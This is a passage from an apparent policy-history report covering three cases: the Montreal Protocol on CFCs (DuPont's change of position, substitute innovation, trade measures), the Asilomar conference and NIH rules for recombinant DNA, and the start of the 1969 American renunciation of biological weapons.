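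Thirty-four countries agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research but set no limit on CFCs, which it mentioned only in an annex.

### DuPont changes sides

Two months later British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone above Antarctica had been disappearing every spring. Existing models had predicted a gradual decline. The "ozone hole" was a focusing event that had injured nobody, and Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger "even if it was not a scientific one". Pictures of it reached the public long before aircraft measurements firmly tied it to chlorine in late 1987, just after governments had signed the treaty.

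In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, but CFCs brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue in 1986. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". For the next decade it argued that the evidence was too uncertain to justify new rules.

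By the mid-1980s, growing sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost spray-can business. In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and Mac McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, modelled the effects of continued growth, and nearly every scenario ended in significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise above its current level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont let the Alliance announce its own change of policy first, then declared support for an international limit in September 1986.

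At this stage DuPont wanted a limit, not a phase-out. It still said that the science did not justify an immediate reduction, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted 10. It eventually backed the treaty's 50 per cent cut because the likely alternative was a stricter American law.

In March 1988, six months after the treaty, DuPont pledged to stop producing CFCs altogether. A scientific panel convened by NASA had reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending nearly all production, and DuPont's management announced the phase-out within a week.

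Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's strategy largely by profit. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to discount them heavily for large customers. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the engineering skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. Customers would not choose to pay such prices, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because CFCs made up only a small part of a refrigerator's price.

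But profit alone does not explain why DuPont changed its mind in 1986 and not in 1980. DuPont had fought the EPA's earlier proposal, even though it too would have created a market for expensive substitutes. By 1986, the ozone hole had made regulation much more likely, and Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. Unlike the EPA's proposal, a treaty would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors. American firms had lost part of the world market because of the spray-can ban while European producers carried on, and DuPont made its support for the treaty conditional on assurances that Europeans would gain no advantage from it. Fear of uneven national rules therefore fits the timing better than profit does, though the prospect of profit made the change much easier to accept.

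Reputation seems to have mattered most in DuPont's 1988 decision to withdraw from CFCs. Its vice-president for external affairs warned his colleagues that another producer might withdraw first, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may well be true, since management had already concluded in 1986 that the company's future lay with substitutes.

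Fear of legal liability may also have motivated DuPont, because its own scientists had concluded that growing sales would damage the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials with their account, do not mention liability. A lawsuit would also have been hard to win, because no patient could show whose CFCs had caused a particular skin cancer.

### Resistance in Europe and in Washington

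European producers still had their spray-can market and saw less reason to change. They denied that alternatives existed, even though European sprays sold in the United States had been CFC-free since the American ban. They suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and wanted regulation to exploit it. In 1987 they reluctantly accepted a limit, but only one high enough to let production keep growing. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, and Andersen and colleagues describe Britain's ICI as obstructive even after the signing.

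Formal negotiations began in December 1986. The American delegation wanted a freeze, then an automatic cut of 20 per cent and later a further 30 per cent. The European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed the 30 per cent cut. The European position softened after Britain, the leading opponent of controls, handed over the Community's rotating presidency, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium in charge of its negotiations.

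The American position almost collapsed as well. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, shows how much of the cabinet opposed it. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group that questioned the science and rejected the further 30 per cent cut. The State Department and the EPA defended it. George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned that a retreat would embarrass the country and could lead to American-only controls, because the courts would probably order the EPA to act if there was no treaty. DuPont had much the same business-minded case for an international agreement.

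On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him. Shultz had pressed the case privately, and Reagan had twice had skin cancer removed. The Iran-Contra scandal had also weakened the conservatives in his administration. The conditions in the first section, however favourable, did not guarantee an outcome that depended on what one president decided over six days.

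Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. The EPA proposed domestic rules that December, in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously the following March.

### Costs, benefits and national interest

Economists supplied one of the State Department's best arguments. Moore (1987), a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, set out the calculations for the council in *Ozone Background Paper*. They covered skin-cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075.

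| Step | Deaths avoided | Value of the benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20 per cent cut | 992,900 | About $1.3 trillion | At most $13 billion |
| Further 30 per cent cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | No figure given |

The estimated benefits of the first step were roughly 100 times its costs. Five days later, a paper for the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) meeting called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". The council of economists had at first been sceptical of regulation, so its support was harder for Hodel's group to dismiss.

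Moore's estimate of the benefits is uncertain. He left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and crop damage, which lowered the estimate, but he also assumed that people would do nothing to protect themselves from stronger sunlight, which raised it. Some critics reject such estimates entirely. *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, says the EPA "grossly overstated" the benefits of the ozone rules it issued in the early 1990s. Even if Moore's benefits were ten times too high, the first step would still have been worth ten times its cost. But the cabinet was mainly fighting over the further 30 per cent, and Moore conceded that the ratio of benefits to costs was much smaller for that step.

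The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used such figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) to argue, following the economist Scott Barrett, that the United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have gained by making the cuts alone. In his account, self-interest was reason enough for the United States to act, so the treaty was not a solution to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does badly by pursuing their own interest and does better under a binding agreement. Sunstein contrasted this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which American officials expected to cost their country more than it gained.

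Barrett's theory gives little reason for optimism about treaties in general. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts while all countries share the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to others, and no world government can punish those that do. In Barrett's model, a large group of countries holds together only when cuts are cheap, and then most of those countries would have made the cuts without a treaty.

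Sunstein argues that the United States stood to gain from acting alone, yet it did not extend its controls beyond spray cans for nine years. His argument concerns the costs and benefits officials perceived, and in the early 1980s they were reading forecasts of very little ozone loss, which partly explains the delay. Another reason is that a country can gain from acting alone while its producers lose. The treaty removed the producers' main objection by imposing the cuts on their rivals too, which helped it win approval in Washington even if the country as a whole did not strictly need it. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, in a response accompanying a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, also questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method for such problems.

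### Trade measures against countries that stayed out

A treaty binding only some countries could have moved CFC production to the others. The protocol therefore restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and threatened to ban imports from non-members of goods made with CFCs. A country that refused to join would struggle to buy CFCs from members and might later be unable to sell them electronics or refrigerators. Each new member gave the remaining countries more reason to join, since they had one fewer unrestricted trading partner.

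The trade measures had force because nearly all the large producers and users signed at the start. Many of the developing-country factories that used CFCs also belonged to multinational companies or exported goods to rich countries. Barrett considered the trade measures the solution to the enforcement problem. They also gave chemical companies a reason to believe that the limits would last, which mattered for their research decisions.

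### Were the substitutes ready?

According to many accounts of the treaty, industry already had replacements for CFCs. Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives, and Barrett's theory fits that account well. If that account is true, the protocol mainly formalized a change already under way.

In 1987 companies could cheaply cut their use of CFCs a good deal by recycling them and preventing leaks, but further cuts looked expensive and uncertain. Chemists had known most of the promising replacement molecules for decades, and factories already made one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities. But nobody had used most of these molecules in a commercial refrigerator or air conditioner, and companies still had to test their toxicity, find cheap ways to make them and adapt equipment. An international team assembled by the EPA estimated that new substitutes would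 cost three to five times as much as CFCs.

Dugoua (2025), the published version of the study mentioned above, measures how much of this work came after the treaty. She counted the American patents and scientific articles each year that mentioned 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. The numbers were low and nearly flat until 1987, then rose steeply. To allow for a general boom in chemical research, she compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone.

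Her first method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more the substitutes' counts rose after 1987 than those of 28 comparison chemicals, which she chose because their counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. The method assumes that the two groups' counts would have continued to follow similar trends if governments had not acted.

Her second method treats the 14 substitutes as a single item and compares it with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of comparison chemicals chosen to match the substitutes closely up to 1985. The gap between the two after the treaty is the estimated effect. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Dugoua repeated the calculation for each comparison chemical as if the treaty had applied to it. The gap for the real substitutes was unusually large.

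| Method | Extra patents, 1988 to 1992 | Extra articles, 1988 to 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 21 a year for each substitute (almost 400 per cent) | 13 a year for each substitute (over 500 per cent) |
| Synthetic control | 84 a year in total (135 per cent) | 49 a year in total (177 per cent) |

The smaller figures are probably more reliable, because about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one substitute and the first method counts each of those patents more than once. But research more than doubled on either measure.

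Dugoua argues against the possibility that companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them worth patenting. Monthly figures show that patent applications rose gradually after the signing. If firms had already had finished inventions, applications should have jumped within months as each firm hurried to file before its competitors. Secrecy would also have been difficult, since a producer had to test its chemicals with the customers who would use them. Of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before.

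However, she also reports that DuPont and another American producer, Allied, applied within weeks of the treaty for patents that other inventors later cited heavily. These two firms probably had a head start, which is not surprising given DuPont's $70 million of earlier research. The claim that industry had a complete solution ready looks wrong, but some of the most valuable work may already have been well advanced.

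The rise in patents is also hard to attribute to the treaty alone. Dugoua's estimates include the effects of later amendments and national laws, and the proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole came at almost the same time as the signing. Comparing the substitutes with benzene cannot separate these influences, because news about ozone affected only the substitutes. Dugoua checked whether consumer pressure was responsible and found that patents also rose for substitutes with purely industrial uses. But a company making industrial coolants could still have read the scientific news and expected stricter rules.

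By the test in the first section, a substitute existed in 1987 for the cut that governments adopted. Industry had conceded that it could develop replacements within about five years, and this promise was credible because the first deep cuts were further off than that. Industry made no such promise for a complete phase-out, and governments did not agree to a phase-out in 1987. This partly resolves Karen Litfin's "chicken-and-egg" problem, because a partial substitute made a partial rule possible, and the rule then gave industry a reason to search for the remaining substitutes.

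### From half to nothing

Economists call this effect induced innovation. A restriction makes an activity more expensive, so companies invest in alternatives, which make the next restriction cheaper to meet. Dugoua adds this idea to Barrett's model. If each round of cuts makes the next one cheaper, countries can start with a treaty that requires little more than they would have done anyway and later reach targets that none of them would have accepted at the start.

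In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to control two other chemicals. The rich countries, which used more than 80 per cent of CFCs, created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments also began to control hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies had been selling as substitutes although they too destroy some ozone. World production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

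Companies had some choice in how quickly they gave up CFCs during these years. Falkner stresses that the treaty set the same limits for every industry, yet some stopped using CFCs far sooner than others. Electronics manufacturers had called one CFC solvent essential and expected it to be among the hardest to replace. Several then switched to other cleaning methods or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and world consumption of the solvent fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. Refrigerator makers waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept rising until 1990.

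Europe's position changed as its producers changed theirs. Hoechst, the largest German manufacturer, endorsed an eventual phase-out of CFCs in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut and Greenpeace had begun campaigning against the company. CFCs made up only about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's turnover, and its managers did not think the business was worth more bad publicity. Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. In 1989 the Community decided to stop using the regulated CFCs by 2000. A day later, President Bush announced the same goal for the United States, provided that safe substitutes were available.

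DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics firms took away its most profitable remaining CFC customers, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, which were a substitute. An industry that accepts regulation in order to sell a substitute may find that governments regulate the substitute too.

### Did experts drive the outcome?

Peter Haas attributed the ozone treaty to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Litfin disagreed, arguing that scientific knowledge does not lead to a single policy, because people with their own interests decide how to interpret and present it.

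DuPont's history partly supports Haas's theory. Steed and McFarland persuaded their managers twice, in 1986 and 1988, using models and measurements that they shared with government scientists. The president's economists also behaved much as the theory predicts. They were doubtful at first but supported a strong treaty after studying the EPA's risk assessment.

But much of the evidence favours Litfin. The Academy's forecasts fell in the early 1980s while the basic theory stayed the same, and opponents of regulation used the lower numbers effectively. In 1987 Hodel and Shultz had the same assessments but wanted different treaties. Falkner makes a similar point about the 1988 report, which prescribed no policy. DuPont read it as a reason to stop production, while most companies using CFCs still said the existing treaty was enough.

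The size of the first cut is hard to explain by expert agreement. In 1986 EPA officials said publicly that chlorine would keep accumulating in the atmosphere unless the world cut CFC production by 85 per cent immediately. DuPont's scientists recommended a freeze, and European producers wanted room to grow. Governments compromised between these positions on a 50 per cent cut, spread over a decade.

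## Rules for recombinant DNA research, 1973 to 1982

The limits on recombinant DNA research began with the researchers themselves, unlike the limits on CFCs, which followed years of argument with manufacturers. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued safety rules that its grant-holders had to follow. Congress then considered extending the rules to private companies, and some of the scientists who had first warned of the risks lobbied against the extension.

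### What the scientists feared

To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut DNA from two sources with enzymes that leave ends able to join. One piece, the vector, is usually a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, or the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. The vector carries the foreign DNA into a living cell, the host, which copies that DNA every time it divides. By 1976 scientists had already put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *E. coli*, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976).

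Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, to DNA from a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and bacteria that escape from a laboratory can multiply. According to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course in June 1971. One of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment.

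Carcinogenic gut bacteria remained the most prominent fear. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, lists others, including drug-resistant microbes and new plant diseases. All of these fears were conjecture. Some evidence about SV40 was even reassuring, since millions of people had received it in contaminated early polio vaccines in the 1950s with no sign of harm.

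### From a letter to a meeting

In the summer of 1973, at a Gordon Research Conference (a specialist scientific meeting), Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited and then worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the request in a letter, which *Science* published that September. The Academy formed a committee and put Berg in charge.

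In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these experiments as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The committee also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and proposed an international meeting.

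Cook-Deegan found no known violation of this moratorium. It lasted only about seven months, the field was small, and many of the field's leading figures had signed the letter. The pause was voluntary, so it did not yet count as early action, but it gave NIH time to write binding rules before the experiments spread.

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers left human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists there recalled that his job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them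 if a dangerous organism escaped.

The participants decided that most research should resume with precautions matched to the hazard, while the most dangerous experiments should wait. Agreement was broad, but James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, voted against the organisers' statement even though he had signed the 1974 letter. Joshua Lederberg also voted against it, as did Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer. NIH's advisory committee met the day the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research.

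No accident had prompted the scientists' precautions. Time's *Doomsday* reported that newspapers had paid little attention to the subject before Asilomar and then "erupted with scare headlines". The publicity resulted from the precautions, so it could not have caused them. Early action therefore does not require a focusing event, at least when specialists can see the danger for themselves and an agency already has the power to act.

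### Matching the precautions to the experiment

NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Their principle was that precautions should be strict at first, because the hazards were speculative, and should change only when substantial new information justified it. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that the guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. One, physical containment, had four levels and kept organisms inside the laboratory.

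| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory following standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Restricted entry during experiments; no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| P3 | Controlled access, safety cabinets, and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated building or area with air locks, sealed cabinets and a shower on the way out |

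Biological containment meant choosing a host and vector that would probably not survive outside the laboratory. There were three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 combined the common laboratory strain K12, which does not normally settle in the human gut, with a vector that could not easily spread to other bacteria. EK2 required genetic changes that weakened the host or vector further, for instance by making the bacteria dependent on special nutrients or sensitive to bile. Laboratory tests had to show that the foreign DNA would hardly ever survive outside. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm the same weakness.

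A biologist studying one chicken gene would have faced less strict precautions as she learned more about what was in her bacteria.

| Stage of the work | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Inserting a mixture of fragments of all the chicken's DNA | P3 and EK2 |
| Inserting one fragment, at least 99 per cent pure and free of harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| Working with a thoroughly studied colony that carries only harmless chicken DNA | P2 and EK1 |

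The first stage needed the strictest conditions because nobody could know every gene in the mixture. For a monkey gene, the first stage would have required P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3, because monkey tissue was more likely to contain viruses that infect people. NIH had not yet certified any EK3 bacteria, so in practice this stage could be done only with P4 and EK2, in the few laboratories that met the P4 standard.

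The guidelines also prohibited NIH-funded researchers from using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms, inserting genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or deliberately releasing a recombinant organism into the environment.

NIH conceded that confidence in all this rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was so little experience with the experiments.

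### Containment as the substitute

Containment let molecular biologists keep studying almost all the same genes with a smaller chance that anything would escape, just as underground testing had let the weapons laboratories keep testing. This made the rules much easier to accept than a ban, and it explains why people eager to do the research could meet and agree to restrict it.

When scientists reached agreement at Asilomar, the safer way of doing the experiments was only partly ready. Laboratories already used physical containment to work on known diseases, but the weakened bacteria had yet to be developed. By January 1977, almost two years later, NIH had certified only three combinations of host and vector at the EK2 level. There was no safer way to do the prohibited experiments, so researchers had to wait.

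An episode at the University of California, San Francisco, shows how the rules could delay research. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich isolated and copied the rat insulin gene, which scientists were racing to do. He had used a plasmid that the advisory committee had approved but NIH's director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria carrying it in March and repeated the work with a plasmid certified in April, and his laboratory announced the result in May. The second plasmid was technically inferior and, according to Cook-Deegan, less safe. The rules therefore delayed one of the leading laboratories by about two months without making that experiment safer, though this was a small loss compared with giving up the research.

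### Enforcement through grants

NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, though it had no power to give scientists orders. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards of their work and describe the containment. Their university had to set up a committee to certify that its facilities complied, and NIH's scientific reviewers then checked the hazard estimate and the containment. By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had said they would hold their own grantees to the same guidelines.

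NIH carried out its threat to withhold grants when it learned of a problem. Charles Thomas of Harvard lost the use of his recombinant DNA grants for five months because of missing paperwork, though investigators cleared him of breaking the safety rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department, although his breach of the rules protecting patients was the more serious offence.

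Violations were harder to detect. NIH's recombinant DNA office admitted it was "desperately understaffed", and the public learned of Ullrich's mistake from a reporter for *Science* six months after he had destroyed the bacteria. NIH took no further action. A federal judge later found facts that NIH's investigation had missed.

Private companies that took no federal money had no such funding to lose if they ignored the guidelines, so the guidelines were no more binding on them than the moratorium of 1974. Singer wrote that NIH expected extensive voluntary compliance and that officials were looking for ways to cover privately funded research.

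### Cambridge demands a say

On the day Fredrickson issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who was hostile to the plan, told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" and explain their abbreviations, according to the recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). A protester held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!"

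Local scientists were divided. The Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard said she was "frankly terrified" of interfering with evolution. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also created a board of residents to examine the risks.

The review board had about eight members (accounts differ). Cambridge Day describes a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development, none of whom had done biological research. The board ran its meetings like a jury trial. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under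 rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council made almost all of the board's recommendations law in February. After his proposal for a complete ban failed, Vellucci voted for the ordinance with everyone else.

The council had extended the moratorium while the board worked, so the process delayed the riskier research by about seven months. Some scientists would not wait. Tom Maniatis, then a young Harvard professor, moved his laboratory to New York State. But Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the episode did no lasting damage to the city as a place for such work.

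*Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston-area debate, argues that Cambridge turned a question of national research policy into one of urban public health. The change also had legal consequences, because a city can impose health rules on anyone within its limits, whoever pays for the research.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Edward Kennedy had objected to Asilomar from the start. The scientists, he said, "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." His 1977 bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that the commission could also have revoked licences and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over a few years. In March 1977, almost everyone in Washington assumed that there would be a law, and people were arguing about what it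 would say.

By then some of the scientists who had first warned about the research had decided that it was safe. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, an article from the time, reported their "intensive effort" to block the strictest proposals, particularly Kennedy's. They argued that a new law would create an expensive bureaucracy and add little safety, and that public-health law already let the government regulate work with disease-causing organisms.

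They also feared that more towns would regulate the research as Cambridge had. Harvard lobbied for preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state and local laws on the same subject. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the university supported a bill from Representative Paul Rogers that contained strong language on federal standards, then withdrew its support when an amendment weakened that language. Harley Staggers, who chaired the House commerce committee, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft another version. In 1978 Staggers and Rogers backed a more modest bill that would have applied the NIH guidelines to everyone, including companies, for two years.

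None of the bills became law. The lobbying probably contributed, but so did the new safety evidence and the dispute over preemption. Some universities would evidently have accepted a statute if it had protected them from regulation by their city councils. DuPont had a similar motive when it supported an ozone treaty that would bind its competitors. But scientists could keep working under NIH's rules without a new law, so they had less reason than DuPont to compromise.

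### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH began to loosen the guidelines in 1978, and Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. The case for relaxing them rested on four findings:

- more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA had caused no known harm;
- in the cases that scientists had tested, the altered bacteria competed poorly with ordinary ones;
- evidence was growing that similar combinations of DNA arise in nature;
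- specialists in infectious disease agreed almost unanimously that K12 could not colonise a healthy gut or become a dangerous germ by acquiring a piece of foreign DNA.

The clean record is the weakest of the four. Even if each investigation had carried a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, there would have been about an 8 per cent chance that all 250 passed without incident. Containment may also explain part of the record. The evidence about K12 is stronger because it concerns the mechanism that people had feared, and because it came from people with the relevant expertise. Grace points out that judging the hazard required knowledge of infectious disease and epidemiology, which the molecular biologists at Asilomar probably lacked.

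Because the federal bills had failed, NIH could relax its guidelines without asking Congress. A working group under Susan Gottesman prepared another major revision based on a written evaluation of the risks, and NIH adopted it in 1982. This flexibility was useful because the danger turned out to be smaller than expected, but it also left oversight dependent on NIH's continued interest. In 2019 NIH replaced the advisory committee with a new panel, and the Center for Genetics and Society reports that NIH has since ended that panel too.

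### Responsible precaution or exclusion

Berg was still proud of Asilomar in 2008, when he wrote that it had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Grace's study supports parts of this view. The scientists took a new and uncertain risk seriously, and nobody is known to have broken their moratorium. However, she found that most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real. The main exception was better laboratory safety, which Berg later considered one of the most important results.

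The critics object mainly to who made the decisions and which questions they considered. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the scientists reduced the issue to the risks they knew best and left out ethics, security and the effects of commercial use. It also argues that self-regulation was a tactic for avoiding legislation. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut 2025) adds that this approach won scientists autonomy in the short run but ultimately produced "reactive distrust". Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge review board, and the historian Susan Wright made related criticisms in earlier books about the controversy.

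The charge of exclusion is largely fair for Asilomar, where scientists chose the participants and the agenda. It is less fair for the NIH guidelines, because NIH held a public hearing in February 1976 and consulted advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment before issuing them. But the committee that drafted the guidelines consisted almost entirely of scientists and doctors, including some who did this kind of research. Its only clear outsider in July 1976 was a professor of public affairs.

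*CRISPR Democracy* blames Asilomar's narrow agenda for part of the later conflict over genetically modified crops, because the meeting did not consider releasing organisms on purpose. The 1976 guidelines did prohibit such releases, but this postponed the public argument about crops without settling it. It is hard to know whether a broader meeting in 1975 would have made that argument less bitter.

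Cambridge provides the best evidence on whether a more open process would have produced different rules. Residents with no research experience heard both sides and reached almost the same conclusion as NIH. Berg's defenders can cite this as evidence that the experts had judged the risk sensibly. But it also undermines the main practical argument for keeping the public out, since the residents did not panic and the research went ahead. The city had asked them only about public health, though, so their conclusion does not show what citizens would have decided about the ethical and commercial questions that critics most wanted to discuss.

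In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, opened with three competing accounts of the original meeting. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* summarises them as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. Participants did not settle on one account. Civil society groups issued a statement against self-regulation, and GMWatch, a campaign site, reported that some critics had been unable to get in, though at least one campaigner attended on a grant. The organisers released a collection of "entreaties" on the governance of biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, but the meeting produced no single statement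 like the one the 1975 meeting had given NIH to turn into rules.

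## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting left military uses of biology off their agenda. By then the United States had given up biological weapons, which spread germs to kill or disable people, animals or crops. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced all use of them and limited future American research to defence.

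### The arsenal and the sheep

The American programme began during the Second World War. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson called it "very extensive" in PBS's *Dr. Matthew Meselson*. Its main sites were Fort Detrick in Maryland, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified records, describes researchers blowing Q fever germs over vaccinated volunteer soldiers and staging mock attacks in the New York subway. The stockpile included 220 pounds of anthrax, and research cost about $20 million a year.

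The accident that drew public attention to this work involved a chemical weapon, the nerve agent VX. In March 1968 the Army tested a system for spraying VX from an aircraft at Dugway. The next day sheep began to die in a nearby valley. More than 6,000 died, and they had been grazing an average of about 30 miles from the test. The Army said it was "definitely not responsible" and had run no recent hazardous tests. A week later, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024), the Pentagon mistakenly released a report confirming the test. Woolf's *Army* (1998), published in the Salt Lake Tribune, revealed that the Army had long had proof of nerve agent in the area where the sheep died.

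Officials and journalists usually spoke of "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject, so anger about nerve gas extended to the germ programme. Americans were already complaining about the tear gas and defoliants their forces used in Vietnam. A text in the 1969 Congressional Record called the sheep deaths the first major incident at home and credited Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, with making the facts public.

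That summer, a Senate committee that usually defended military programmes cut the funding, which The Press' *Chemical Warfare U.S. Bid To Cut Programme* (1969) called the first concrete step by Congress to curb this work. Much of the credit went to Senator Thomas McIntyre. On 11 August the Senate passed his amendment to control chemical and biological agents by 91 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 62*. The resulting law took effect on 19 November, six days before Nixon's announcement. It did not abolish the weapons, but it made them harder to test and move. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists its restrictions on transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal.

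### The review

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review of the whole subject on 30 April 1969 because he expected criticism to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one four weeks later. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Pentagon was late with its contribution, so Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. In October, Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, urged Kissinger to accept a scientific panel's advice that the United States renounce offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks.

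National Security Council staff summarised the findings in late October. They considered germ weapons unreliable and hard to control. Retaliation with germs would also come too late, because officials would first have to recognise an unusual outbreak as an attack and then wait for their own germs to infect the enemy. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and set out four options.

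| Option | The staff's assessment | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all types, including lethal germs | Unacceptable political cost and no offsetting military advantage | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only germs that disable people | High political cost; useful mainly for striking first at a weak, unprepared enemy | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for both attack and defence | High political cost and doubtful military value | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
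| Research for defence only | Enough to meet the threat | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs |

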